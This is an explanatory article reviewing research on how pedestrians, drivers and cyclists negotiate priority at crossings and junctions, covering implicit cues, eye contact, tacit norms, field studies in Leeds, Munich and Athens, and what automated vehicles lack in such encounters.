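# How Pedestrians and Automated Vehicles Negotiate Who Goes First: Unwritten Norms, Hesitation and Scenario Mapping

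## What it means to negotiate a crossing

Pedestrians and drivers often reach the same stretch of road at about the same time, and one of them has to go first. Traffic law covers many of these meetings. Where there is no signal or marked crossing, people mostly settle the order themselves within a few seconds by slowing, stepping forward, looking or holding back. Researchers call this negotiation, though people rarely speak. Their interest has grown with the arrival of automated vehicles, meaning those that do all the driving, at least in some places, with no human ready to take over. The software in such a vehicle and the people nearby have to predict each other's behavior.

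*Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions* (2019) gives an example from downtown Boston. A woman driving along a busy street sees a pedestrian on the pavement, halfway along a block and away from any marked crossing, walking towards the kerb and looking in her direction. The pedestrian pauses. The driver slows, and the pedestrian walks across in front of the car. It is hard to say why the pedestrian went first. Perhaps the driver slowed because of the pause, or perhaps she would have slowed anyway. The pedestrian may have been waiting for the car to brake, or may have been about to cross.

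### When two road users interact

In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) offer a vocabulary for analyzing such scenes. They found that earlier researchers had used words such as "conflict" and "interaction" in incompatible senses. They begin with the space-sharing conflict, a situation from which an observer can infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. In Boston, that space is the strip of road just ahead of the car.

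A space-sharing conflict is a looser concept than a collision course, which Svensson (1998) defines as a state in which two road users will collide unless one of them changes speed or direction. A pedestrian standing at the kerb is not on a collision course with anyone, but a driver can see that they may want to cross. Conversely, a car heading towards a busy crossing may be on a collision course with a pedestrian, but an observer who sees that the car has a red light expects it to stop and infers no conflict.

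Whether a space-sharing conflict exists depends on the observer, because the definition rests on inference. Markkula and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who approaches the road while absorbed in a phone. The driver sees an obvious conflict, but the pedestrian, who has not noticed the car, is aware of none. A bystander who thinks the pedestrian has seen the car and means to stop would call the conflict merely potential. For each observer, the conflict ends when they no longer expect the car and the pedestrian to want the same space at once, either because somebody changed course or because the observer learned more. This makes the concept hard to measure, since a researcher watching a video cannot know anyone's intentions. The defence is that road users cannot know each other's intentions either and must act on what they infer.

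In this framework, an interaction is a situation in which the same space-sharing conflict influences the behaviour of at least two road users. A conflict influences behaviour if, without it, the behaviour would have been different or would not have occurred. If only one road user adapts, as when a pedestrian waits while a driver passes at a steady speed without a noticeable glance, the situation is not an interaction. The Boston scene is an interaction if the pause and the braking were both responses to the conflict. It is not one if the driver was slowing for a traffic light further on, though a video of it might look identical.

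Some encounters are hard to classify, as when a driver notices a pedestrian and then deliberately looks away to show that she will not yield. Markkula and colleagues would count this as an interaction, but establishing that it happened could take eye-tracking data. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* summarises recordings of American traffic in which drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in both directions in 60% of encounters. These exchanges usually came near the beginning, and later only one of them was still signalling. Exchanging cues is not quite the same as mutual adaptation, so the figure is a rough guide to how often both sides take part.

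Real streets also hold more than two people. *Operationalizing Dyadic Urban Traffic Interaction Studies* (2025), a guide to running experiments with the framework, breaks larger scenes into pairs, on the assumption that people deal with the most immediate threat first. This is convenient in a laboratory but fits less well with a virtual-reality result in Lee and Domeyer's collection, in which participants crossed earlier and more confidently in a group.

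### Seven types of behaviour

Anyone passing through a space-sharing conflict has to move and to perceive what is going on. For each of these tasks, Markkula and colleagues distinguish between doing it, signalling to others about it, and asking others to do it. Showing appreciation, or the lack of it, is a seventh type of behaviour. The table applies these types to the Boston encounter, with a wave, a search for eye contact and a gesture of thanks added so that every type has an example.

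| Type | What the behaviour does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Movement-achieving | Determines how a road user moves or stays put | The driver brakes |
| Movement-signalling | Gives information on how the road user intends to move | The braking suggests that the car will let the pedestrian pass |
| Movement-requesting | Gives information on how the road user would like others to move | The driver waves the pedestrian across |
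| Perception-achieving | Determines what the road user perceives | The pedestrian looks towards the car |
| Perception-signalling | Gives information on what the road user perceives | The turned head suggests that the pedestrian has seen the car |
| Perception-requesting | Gives information on what the road user would like others to perceive | The pedestrian tries to catch the driver's eye |
| Appreciation-signalling | Shows whether the road user appreciates what another did | The pedestrian raises a hand in thanks |

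Braking appears twice in the table because one act can be of several types. It slows the car and tells the pedestrian that the car is slowing. Because it is clearly a response to the pedestrian, it also shows that the driver has noticed them, which makes it perception-signalling. The walk to the kerb achieves movement and signals an intention to cross. The pause is harder to code. It achieves movement (staying put counts), gives the pedestrian time to look, and signals something about what comes next, but a driver could read it as "I will wait" or "I am about to go". A behaviour counts as a signal if another person can draw information from it, whether or not anyone meant to convey that information.

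When an act belongs to several types, the framework separates its primary impact from its secondary ones. A driver's wave primarily asks the pedestrian to go and secondarily signals that the driver will wait. Markkula and colleagues found no report of a road user making a pure request. A police officer directing traffic could make one, because the officer isn't trying to get through. A road user who waves another through also commits to waiting, so the pedestrian can fairly object if the driver then rolls forward.

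### Implicit cues and explicit signals

The same types lead to a distinction, found in most research on pedestrians and automated vehicles, between implicit cues and explicit signals. With an implicit cue, a road user changes how they move or what they perceive, and at the same time tells or asks others something. Examples are slowing, stopping short and stepping forward. An explicit signal, such as a hand gesture, a horn or a headlight flash, communicates without changing the sender's own movement or perception.

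Researchers differ on whether a glance counts as explicit communication. *How Do We Study Pedestrian Interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists eye contact as explicit, alongside gestures. Under the definition of Markkula and colleagues, a look at the driver is implicit, because the pedestrian also looks in order to see the car. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of explicit communication from similar footage. Waves, honks and flashes are explicit under both definitions, but they were rare at the junctions that Merat and colleagues observed.

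Explicit signals can also be ambiguous. Markkula and colleagues' survey of field observations includes drivers who flashed their headlights when giving way and others who did so when they meant to go first. The receiver has to work out which the driver means, largely from whether the car is slowing down.

### How strangers coordinate

Researchers from several fields had studied these meetings before 2020. Traffic-safety researchers examine collision courses and how road users escape them. Game theorists model each party's choice as a response to what the other is likely to do, given the payoffs of going first, waiting and colliding. Sociologists treat the meeting as a brief social encounter, with its own courtesies and ways of giving offence. Researchers who start from linguistics treat a manoeuvre or a flash of the headlights as something like an utterance, which can serve as a request or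 a promise.

The sociological view owes most to Erving Goffman, who described both cars and pedestrians in *Relations in Public* (1971) as "vehicular units", or shells with a human pilot. A pedestrian's shell, in this description, is clothes and skin. He argued that two processes let these units share a thoroughfare. The first is "externalization", or "body gloss", in which people move so that others can read their course, their speed and how firmly they intend to keep to it. The second is scanning, in which people briefly check whoever comes into range, then stop paying attention to anyone who poses no problem.

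When a quick check leaves doubt, Goffman's pedestrians indicate a course, then look at the other person's eyes or line of sight to see whether that person has noticed. If doubt remains, one party proposes an arrangement with a brief signal and the other agrees. A proposal that slightly favours the other person usually succeeds. The pause in Boston may have been a check of this kind, to find out whether the driver was paying attention. Goffman was describing American pavements, though, where people can twist aside at the last instant and a bump does little harm. A crossing involves both the formal understandings he considered central on the road and the informal ones he said dominate among pedestrians.

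In *Language use*, Herbert Clark (1996), a psychologist of language, defines a joint action as one that an ensemble of people carries out by acting in coordination with each other. His example is Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers waltzing; the same steps in separate rooms would not be a waltz. A crossing is also a joint action. The pedestrian's step into the road makes sense only together with the driver's braking, and each has to anticipate what the other will do.

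What lets them anticipate it is common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the participants share about the activity. Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg, in *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* (the initials stand for computer-supported cooperative work), list four "coordination devices" from Clark's theory, and each has a counterpart at the kerb:

- Explicit agreement: the driver waves and the pedestrian nods.
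- Convention, a community's solution to a problem that keeps recurring: drivers stop at a red light.
- Precedent: a pedestrian who uses the same corner daily has seen drivers there give way, and expects it again.
- Salience, where the scene makes one move obvious: a queue has already brought the car to a halt, leaving a gap in front of it.

Critics object that common ground exists only in people's heads, where researchers cannot observe it. Nova and colleagues reply that agreements and salient features of a scene are observable. This only partly answers the objection for crossings. A camera can record a wave or a gap in the queue, but when nobody gestures and the scene doesn't indicate who should go first, people have to rely on convention and precedent, which a camera does not record.

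### Priority and tacit norms

Legal priority, or right of way, is set by traffic law, while informal priority depends on who local people expect to go first in practice, which may differ from the law. The Boston pedestrian was jaywalking, so the driver presumably had legal priority, but the pedestrian went first. This one case does not establish an informal rule, because the driver may have been doing the pedestrian a favour. Haddington and Rauniomaa (2013), in *Interaction Between Road Users*, studied recordings of British drivers who offered space to others in this way. The pedestrian had informal priority only if people in that part of Boston generally expect drivers to slow for someone who stops at the kerb and looks.

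Such an expectation is a norm. It is tacit when people follow it without stating it and may be unable to state it. Goffman observed that oncoming pedestrians eye each other at about the same moment and distance, an act he called "almost entirely out of awareness". Driving norms can be just as local and unspoken. The sociologist Dale Dannefer, cited in *Operationalizing Dyadic Urban Traffic Interaction Studies*, included among these norms how closely to follow, how to merge, how far to respect right of way and whether to display attention or inattention at the wheel. Asking people to state such norms is unlikely to reveal much, which is one reason to use indirect methods such as scenario mapping, in which participants chart an encounter phase by phase.

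A norm also differs from the behaviour it governs. Hesitation is a behaviour that an observer can time: a pause, slowing or reversal by a road user who has not decided whether to go or wait. The norm is what people expect to follow from it. In one town, drivers may be expected to let a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb go first, while in another the same half-second pause may mean that the pedestrian is giving up a turn. Some hesitation falls under no norm, as when a person stops because the sun is in their eyes.

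Frequency alone, then, is poor evidence of a norm. Nova and colleagues make a related point about conventions and habits. When friends have agreed to have lunch together every Tuesday, the lunch is a convention because each turns up expecting the others to. At a crossing, expectations are easiest to detect when somebody exceeds or disappoints them. The appreciation type is therefore more important than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. A hand raised in thanks suggests that the driver gave more than was due, and an angry horn suggests that someone took more than their due.

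Sociologists disagree about whether such norms exist as rules that anyone could write down beforehand. Goffman treated them as ground rules that people adapt to their circumstances. Smith, in *Interaction in Public Places*, sets out the reply from ethnomethodology, which studies how people produce social order in everyday activities. On this view, the rules are part of the activity, and people generate them as they go. Smith's example is a busy intersection where students cross while talking and resolutely ignore the traffic, a practice known as "doing being oblivious". Out of context this looks like a breach of the rules, but the drivers there do not treat it as one. If Smith is right, a list of local rules would leave out much of what a newcomer needs, which is the skill of seeing which rule the people present are applying.

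### What an automated vehicle lacks, and what it keeps

Automated vehicles are new to these negotiations and have no visible driver. A human driver's head and eyes show pedestrians where the driver is looking, but an automated vehicle's sensors do not usually turn visibly towards what they detect. Markkula and colleagues conclude that such vehicles lack the whole perceptual side of implicit communication. Pedestrians must judge whether the vehicle has detected them from its motion, or from an explicit signal if it has one. Merat and colleagues also point to the lack of an accountable operator. Pedestrians have nobody to thank or reproach, and there is no driver who can commit to waiting by waving them across.

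De Stefani, Broth and Deppermann (2019) observe in *On the road* that people in traffic rely on informal rules and prior experience as well as on the traffic code. Human drivers pick these up locally over years as passengers, pedestrians and learners, but engineers have to supply them to an automated vehicle through data or design. In 2019, Merat and colleagues judged that automated vehicles still dealt with other road users mostly by avoiding collisions. Such software can end a space-sharing conflict by stopping the car, but it has no representation of whose turn it was.

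An automated vehicle still brakes, creeps forward and stops short, and Lee and Domeyer report that road users rely mainly on movement when they decide whether to yield. People will draw conclusions from that movement whether or not an engineer intended it as communication. A car that stops because its software has misread a shadow gives a pedestrian much the same cue as a car that stops to let them cross.

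## The cues pedestrians and drivers use

Pedestrians and drivers learn different things about each other at different distances. When a car is 80 metres away, a pedestrian can roughly judge its speed but cannot make out the driver. The driver sees a figure on the pavement who may or may not want to cross. Once the pedestrian is at the kerb and the car is ten metres away, both have much more information, but by then one of them has often already decided what to do.

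### From first sight to the first step

A pedestrian can judge a distant car by its speed and distance. Theisen, Bergen and colleagues (2025), in *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed*, cite experiments in which people standing at a kerb were equally likely to cross or wait when the car was four to seven seconds away. A car at 50 km/h covers roughly 55 to 100 metres in that time. People judge this time gap imperfectly. When the gap is the same, they cross more often in front of a faster car, probably because it is further away when they decide.

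Expectations also matter at this range. In a doctoral thesis, Tzigieras (2025) modelled pedestrians' beliefs about what an approaching vehicle will do. A model based on the vehicle's observed motion matched average beliefs fairly well, but less well when the vehicle held a constant speed. Tzigieras suggests that pedestrians may use prior knowledge while the vehicle is far away, and that its deceleration matters more as it gets closer. If so, local norms have the most influence before the car's motion shows whether it will follow them.

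Drivers, meanwhile, watch how the pedestrian walks. Theisen and colleagues build on observations of real traffic by Gorrini and colleagues (2018), who divided the pedestrian's approach into three phases: walking at a steady pace, slowing to appraise the traffic, and then either speeding up to cross or slowing further to a stop. Pedestrians slow down in the second phase even when they go on to cross, so a driver who takes the first sign of slowing as an offer to wait will sometimes be wrong.

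Head movements can give an earlier warning. In another experiment that Theisen and colleagues describe, Kloeden and colleagues (2014) fitted motion sensors to the heads of people walking along a pavement beside a road. They could tell from changes in head orientation that someone was about to turn and cross, on average 3.8 seconds before that person veered more than 20 degrees off course.

Body movements give a much shorter warning when someone starts walking from a standstill. Kalantarov and colleagues (2018), in *Pedestrians road crossing decisions and body parts movements*, tracked 20 people as they started across a one-lane road. The head and shoulders moved first, about 0.8 seconds before the ankle. The hips and arms followed, and then the knees. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in 0.8 seconds.

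Onlookers seem able to use whichever of a pedestrian's body cues they can see. Schmidt and Färber (2009) showed people traffic videos with parts of the scene masked and asked whether the pedestrian would cross. Viewers made significantly more mistakes when the whole body was hidden, but not when only the head or only the legs were hidden.

### Six crossing points in Leeds, Munich and Athens

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports how often people used such cues and explicit signals at six urban sites, one in Leeds, one in Athens and four in Munich. None had traffic lights, and drivers had legal priority everywhere except at the Munich zebra crossing.

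The teams worked on weekdays in November and December 2017. They began each observation when a pedestrian was two to five metres from the road and a vehicle was approaching, and ended it when the pedestrian reached the other side. One observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the driver, and they took turns calling out what they saw into a voice recorder. Afterwards they filled in a digital checklist of 99 possible events, which the researchers later merged into 20 categories. The researchers set aside 288 of the 989 observations that had not led to an interaction, leaving 701.

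Explicit signals were very rare. The observers recorded no horns and only two flashes of headlights, well under 1% of cases. Averaged across the sites, about 4% of drivers and about 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. The figure for drivers is less certain because the observers had data on drivers' hands for only 475 encounters, and for none at the Munich jaywalking site. But 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle.

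What the vehicles did depended heavily on the site:

| Site | Interactions | Vehicle slowed for the pedestrian | Vehicle stopped for the pedestrian | Vehicle slowed for other vehicles | Pedestrian slowed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich zebra crossing | 71 | 73% | 55% | 4% | 66% |
| Leeds junction | 200 | 30% | 7% | 58% | 85% |
| Munich junction | 107 | 21% | 21% | 10% | 78% |
| Athens junction | 211 | 17% | 9% | 18% | 56% |
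| Munich traffic island | 87 | 11% | 10% | 9% | 99% |
| Munich jaywalking site | 25 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 96% |

Across the five sites where drivers had priority, 128 of 630 vehicles (20%) slowed for the pedestrian and 65 (10%) stopped. Lee and colleagues give higher averages for these sites, 25% and 17%, but those match their table only if the zebra crossing is included. Either way, drivers who gave way without having to were more likely to slow down than to stop. The researchers infer that an automated vehicle could do the same.

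Slowing is an ambiguous cue, as the Leeds row shows. Vehicles there slowed for other traffic almost twice as often as they slowed for the pedestrian under observation, so a pedestrian at the kerb who saw a car slow down could not safely assume that the driver was giving way. They would also have had to look at the traffic ahead of the car, as the observers presumably did when deciding which box to tick.

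How rare explicit signals appear also depends on which encounters a researcher counts. Lee and colleagues included encounters where a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the shared space at about the same time. At the jaywalking site, 20 of the 25 vehicles kept their pace. At least some of these encounters would not count as interactions under Markkula and colleagues' definition, because only the pedestrian adapted. A sample with many one-sided encounters will contain few waves, since a driver who keeps going has little to signal.

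The researchers also questioned 67 pedestrians in Leeds, 63 in Athens and 14 in Munich just after they had crossed at the three junctions. In Leeds and Athens, people reported using significantly more information from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, than from the driver. About half said they had used no information from the driver. Among the 14 in Munich, the difference was not significant. One respondent in Leeds mentioned "knowledge of normal behaviour at this crossing", which is probably about as direct a reference to a tacit norm as a short street interview can elicit.

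The scoring weakens the comparison between vehicle and driver because it measures how many cues people recalled, not how much each cue influenced their decision. For each kind of information, Lee and colleagues divided the number of cues a person named by the number available. Someone who noticed speed and distance would score two out of seven for the vehicle, while someone who relied entirely on the driver's nod would score only one out of five for the driver.

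The study has other limits. Nearly all the roads had a 50 km/h speed limit, and Lee and colleagues expect more explicit communication where traffic is slower, or when the parties are close together or deadlocked. The teams avoided rush hour because they could not follow two individuals through a crowd, so the study leaves out some of the hardest negotiations. Differences between the cities are also hard to interpret because the pedestrians differed. In Leeds, where the site was next to a university, observers estimated that 83% of the pedestrians were between 18 and 30, while in Athens most were middle-aged and 65% were men walking alone.

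The checklist originally had an entry for clear eye contact, but the researchers removed it after the pilot because observers could not be certain that eye contact had happened. The observations are good evidence that gestures, horns and lights are rare on such roads, but they do not show how often pedestrians and drivers make eye contact.

### How the cues change during an encounter

Totals like these don't show the order of events. In *Decoding the silent dialogue*, Pipkorn, Domeyer and colleagues (2025) looked for that order in recordings of American drivers and pedestrians, using a statistical method called a hidden Markov model.

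Such a model divides an encounter into short time steps. At each step the encounter is in one of a few "hidden" states, which cameras cannot record, and each state makes some visible behaviours more likely than others. In an invented example, the pedestrian might glance at the car in 70% of steps in one state, while the car slows in half of them. In another state, the pedestrian might walk steadily and hardly look up. The model also includes the probability of moving from each state to every other. An algorithm searches for the probabilities that make the recorded behaviour most likely, then estimates which state the encounter was in at each step.

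The model estimates which behaviours tend to occur together and which combinations tend to follow one another, not what anyone was thinking. Researchers usually set the number of states, then name each state after seeing which behaviours it produces, so a label such as "negotiating" is an interpretation. The simplest version also assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. It therefore treats a pedestrian who has waited for 20 seconds the same as one who has just arrived if both are in the same state, even though the first may be losing patience.

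Pipkorn and colleagues counted movement, gaze and waving as visible behaviours and found two-way exchange in 60% of encounters, most of it early. This early timing fits Goffman's account of scanning. Lee and Domeyer add that such exchange between moving road users was least common at zebra crossings and stop signs. People probably have less to work out between themselves there because the markings and signs largely establish who has priority.

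Theisen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center and Chemnitz University of Technology, studied the order of the pedestrian's cues in a more controlled setting. Thirty-six people wearing virtual-reality headsets walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. Each person came out of an alley and crossed a two-lane road 40 times. In nine trials out of ten, a car with nobody at the wheel approached from the left or the right at a constant 30, 40 or 50 km/h. The car never reacted to the pedestrian, and it first came into view when the pedestrian was about 5.5 metres from the kerb.

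The researchers then asked how well head-turning and walking speed separated the trials in which people crossed ahead of the car from those in which they let it pass. They measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen crossing trial would score higher than a randomly chosen waiting trial, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Over the first three seconds, the result was 0.71 for head-turning and 0.64 for walking speed. From about two metres before the kerb, walking speed was the better predictor. By the time people reached the kerb, the result was 0.99 for walking speed and 0.77 for head-turning.

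The early advantage came largely from whether pedestrians looked away from the car after seeing it. Those who were going to cross quickly turned to check the other direction, while those who were going to wait mostly kept watching the car. A pedestrian who looked away was therefore more likely to walk out in front of the car, but a driver could easily assume the opposite.

Some of these findings may not carry over to real streets. Participants walked at 3.4 km/h, compared with 4.3 to 5.8 km/h in outdoor observations, and the treadmill roughly doubled the time they took to slow to a halt. The headset also narrowed their field of view, which affects how people move their heads. When Theisen and colleagues smoothed the data differently, head-turning kept its early lead, but the lead was not always statistically significant. The scores also compare each trial with the same participant's other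 trials, but a driver does not know how much a stranger normally looks around.

### Whether explicit signals come late

From these two studies and a simulator experiment by Yang and colleagues (2024), Lee and Domeyer conclude that encounters start with movement cues and that explicit cues become more frequent as the parties get closer. The studies offer little support for this. Theisen and colleagues compared head-turning with walking speed, both of which are implicit cues under the definition of Markkula and colleagues, and found that the more useful cue shifted from head-turning to walking speed. Their car had no driver who could wave. Yang and colleagues examined how drivers braked and steered, which is relevant to designing how automated vehicles move but not to gestures.

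Only Pipkorn and colleagues included waving. Lee and Domeyer report that they found a change from two-way to one-way signalling, which could happen with or without an increase in waves. If anything, the exchange is busiest at the start, which suggests that many encounters are largely settled before the pedestrian and driver are close.

The claim may still hold for encounters that are not settled early. Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, examined recordings in which drivers yielded to pedestrians. Gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than where regulations made priority clear. Drivers used them to work out who should go, while pedestrians used them to say thank you. A driver and pedestrian who are still undecided will often be close to each other, where a hand behind a windscreen is easier to see.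 Explicit signals could therefore be more frequent at short distances because unresolved encounters end up there. This would also explain why they are so rare in the counts from Leeds, Munich and Athens, where most encounters were probably settled earlier. But the Boston sample contains only drivers who yielded, so it cannot show how often a gesture fails.

### The dispute over eye contact

Road authorities commonly advise pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers. Lee and colleagues quote such advice from California, Arizona and Alberta. Researchers disagree about whether eye contact affects crossings, partly because they have used the term for different things. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) distinguish looking to communicate from looking to see. A pedestrian who turns towards a windscreen may communicate with the driver without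 seeing them at all.

The evidence that eye contact works comes mainly from studies of drivers. In a field experiment by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015), a pedestrian at a crossing looked either into approaching drivers' eyes or above their heads. AlAdawy and colleagues report that significantly more drivers stopped when the pedestrian looked at them. Another study, summarised in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles*, found that drivers approached a crossing faster and braked less gradually when there was no eye contact. Both results concern how drivers respond to being looked at, which does not require the pedestrian to have seen the driver's eyes.

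AlAdawy and colleagues tested whether pedestrians can see a driver and tell where the driver is looking. They photographed a Lincoln saloon from adult eye height, at six distances between 5 and 30 metres and in nine kinds of light, including glare, shade and night. They then asked half of 360 people recruited online whether anyone was in the driver's seat, and the other half where the driver was looking. At 15 metres, 91% of answers about gaze were "I can't see", and even at 5 metres about 60% were. When people did choose one of the two possible gaze answers, they were right about 60% of the time.

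The researchers combined these results with earlier data on the gaps that pedestrians accept. They concluded that at 25 mph (40 km/h) more than 99% of pedestrians would have started to cross before they could see the driver or the driver's gaze. This conclusion is less certain than the photograph results, because a person looking at a still image on a screen sees less than someone at a kerb, who might notice a head turning. The calculation also fits best when pedestrians cross while the car is still some distance away. Others wait for the car to stop, as 46% did in a study of a zebra crossing without lights, which *A qualitative focus groups study* also summarises. By then the driver may be only a few metres away, and the pedestrian has some chance of noticing a glance or a nod, though most people who viewed the photographs could not read the driver's gaze even at 5 metres.

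The share of pedestrians who say they try to make eye contact with drivers varies widely between studies. It was 84% in the zebra-crossing study and 66% in the survey by AlAdawy and colleagues. In the street interviews by Lee and colleagues, only 27% said they had used eye contact to signal that they meant to cross, and the same share said the driver had returned it. The wording of the questions probably accounts for some of the gap. AlAdawy and colleagues asked about a habit, and people may answer such a question by describing what they believe a careful pedestrian does. Lee and colleagues asked about a crossing made moments earlier.

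People can also be mistaken about what they saw. Before the photograph test, 79% of participants believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen and make eye contact, compared with 53% afterwards. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that pedestrians look towards a car, see it slow down, and conclude that their look stopped it. This is a reason for caution about any interviews on tacit norms, because people may sincerely report a cue they did not have.

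Hypothetical choices have the same weakness. Lundgren, Habibovic and colleagues (2017) fitted a dummy steering wheel to a right-hand-drive car so that someone who was not driving appeared to be. AlAdawy and colleagues report that many participants said they would not cross in front of a driverless vehicle, because nothing confirmed that they had been seen, while most were willing to cross when the apparent driver made eye contact. This is good evidence that eye contact reassures people, but weaker evidence of which cues they use in moving traffic.

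The best-known case against eye contact is *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, by Dey and Terken (2017). They argued that a car's motion matters much more to a pedestrian than anything the driver does, and described explicit communication as "rare to non-existent". According to AlAdawy and colleagues, Dey and Terken think pedestrians look for eye contact when a car behaves unexpectedly, to check that the driver knows they are there. If so, eye contact could matter a great deal in the few crossings that go wrong and still hardly show up in averages over hundreds of routine ones.

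Much of the disagreement disappears when the pedestrian's gaze and the driver's gaze are considered separately. A pedestrian's gaze can influence a driver from a fair distance, but pedestrians rarely see a driver's gaze until the car is very close. Both sides cite Sucha, Dostal and Risser (2017). AlAdawy and colleagues cite the article for the finding that drivers usually yield to pedestrians who clearly show that they want to cross, often by seeking eye contact. Lee and colleagues cite it for the finding that pedestrians sometimes do not notice the driver.

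It is still unclear what a driver should conclude from a pedestrian's steady gaze. In the French researchers' field experiment, it made drivers more likely to stop, which suggests that they took it as a request to cross. In the virtual street of Theisen and colleagues, most people who kept watching the car were going to let it pass. The results may differ because the virtual car never reacted, so a gaze could not work as a request. Lee and colleagues recommend eye-tracking to establish when eye contact occurs. Recording pedestrians and drivers simultaneously on a real street, where cars can respond, would show which interpretation is right and at what distance.

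## Who goes first in practice, and how that departs from the law

How a driver interprets a pedestrian's gaze depends partly on whose turn it seems to be. Where pedestrians normally go first, a driver can easily take a steady look as a request to cross, while the same look suggests patience where pedestrians normally wait. Traffic law only partly settles whose turn it is.

The law may oblige one person to wait without entitling the other to push ahead. *Priority of (moped) cyclists*, from the Dutch Municipality of Wassenaar, advises residents that people have priority only once someone gives it to them, and that taking it is prohibited. Austrian law also requires those who give up priority to signal that they are doing so. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021), which gives the Austrian example, treats an encounter as a game played in rounds. One round is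 enough if both parties follow the legal rule. If either departs from it, or they misunderstand each other, they need further rounds, and the law no longer helps much.

Research on who goes first in practice supports five informal rules, some much better than others:

- **Earlier arrival:** whoever reaches the shared space first goes first.
- **Visible commitment:** a road user who has clearly begun or announced a manoeuvre gets to finish it.
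- **Position:** someone near the middle of the road goes before someone at the edge.
- **Following:** once some people have begun to cross, others go with them.
- **Courtesy:** a road user who could go first lets someone else do so.

Any of these patterns may be common without being a norm. It may be only a habit, or it may result from speed and road layout, as when the person who would have to brake hardest keeps going.

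### Priority to the right in Germany

At a German junction without signs or traffic lights, whoever comes from the right has priority. *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study that includes such a junction, cites section 8 of the German traffic code for this rule, which also applies to cyclists. These junctions are useful for studying informal priority because the law is usually clear but nothing on the road reminds people of it. De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues (2013) watched pairs of vehicles meet and found significantly more violations under priority to the right than at junctions where one road had marked priority, which suggests that reminders make a difference.

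*Do cyclists disregard 'priority-to-the-right' more often than motorists?* (Zhang and Theisen, 2024) used recordings of real traffic and found that cyclists departed from Germany's priority-to-the-right rule more often than motorists did. According to Lee and Domeyer, all road users were more likely to give up their own legal priority if they were turning right, if they arrived later than the other person, or if the other person was close to the centre of the road.

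The best evidence for a first-come rule is that people with legal priority let earlier arrivals through. They may have had little choice, however, since a driver who reaches the junction two seconds after a cyclist may find the cyclist already in the way. Cases in which the two arrive close together and both could still stop comfortably would be more informative. If the later arrival usually waits even then, and the earlier one shows annoyance when the other doesn't wait, people probably share an expectation that whoever arrives first goes first.

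The effect of turning right is more likely to come from the layout, since anyone making the turn has to slow down anyway and loses little by waiting. The effect of position is harder to interpret. A road user near the centre may have advanced further into the junction, which would be visible commitment, or may just be harder to get past.

Leschik and Gimm (2026), in *Analysis of interactions between crossing cyclists at intersections based on trajectory data*, studied how cyclists interact at junctions in Braunschweig, Germany. In 171 hours of video from a large junction with a cycle path, they found 120 interactions in which two cyclists passed the same point, or were on course to pass it, within three seconds of each other. The cyclist from the right went first in half of them. At a second junction, in a 30 km/h zone with no cycle path, the cyclist with legal priority went first in 19 of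 35 interactions.

Someone who knew only the legal rule could have predicted these outcomes little better than chance. The cyclists may have been able to predict them much better. If whoever arrived first usually went first, their behaviour would be quite regular even though it matched the law only half the time. Leschik and Gimm mention first arrival as an alternative rule for analysing such recordings, but they did not test it.

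Speed may also have played a part. In most interactions at the second junction, the cyclist who should have waited was riding straight on while the one with priority was turning. When the cyclist going straight on went first, they averaged about 22 to 24 km/h and the other cyclist 15 km/h. Cyclists prefer not to lose momentum, which could explain this behaviour without an unwritten norm. The speeds don't prove this, because giving way itself lowers a cyclist's average speed.

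Another explanation is that cyclists do not know the rule. Leschik and Gimm showed 104 people an animation of the larger junction, in which another cyclist approached from the right. About 54% said they would wait and 41% said they would go first. Among those who thought they knew the rule, more than half wrongly believed that they had priority. A cyclist who goes first because of that belief is trying to follow the law, not an informal norm. But compliance was about as low in the 30 km/h zone, where Leschik and Gimm had expected people to know the rule. The survey did not cover that junction, so it cannot show whether cyclists there knew the rule.

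### A car park, a campus and a golf cart

Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, studied the car park at Leeds railway station, where the law offers little guidance. Vehicles generally kept below 25 km/h. Over four days in December 2017, two observers, each following one party to an encounter, recorded 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers and 124 between two drivers. They counted a road user as taking priority if the other slowed, stopped or changed path to let them pass in front. Pedestrians took priority in 43 of their 66 encounters with drivers, drivers did in 13, and neither did in ten.

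This looks like an informal rule that people on foot go first in car parks, but drivers may also have stopped because there were many pedestrians about and because they lose little by stopping when they are looking for a space or a passenger. If pedestrians expected to go first, some should have protested when a driver went ahead. The observers recorded hand movements by pedestrians in 17% of encounters, but Uttley and colleagues describe hand movements by either party as mostly thanks or indications of who should go. Thanks are only weak evidence against a norm of pedestrian priority, because some people thank drivers out of politeness even when the driver had to stop.

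Looking towards the driver did not help pedestrians to go first. Those who looked took priority in 29 of 43 encounters, and those who did not in 14 of 23. But drivers behaved differently. When the pedestrian had not looked, 15 of 23 drivers slowed without stopping, compared with 12 of 43 when the pedestrian had. Drivers were more likely to stop or keep the same speed if the pedestrian had looked at them. Uttley and colleagues suggest that a look prompts the driver to make a clear decision, while a pedestrian who doesn't look leaves the driver unsure what will happen. In the French field experiment, looking at drivers did make them more likely to stop, but those pedestrians were at a crossing, where the driver can already tell what they want.

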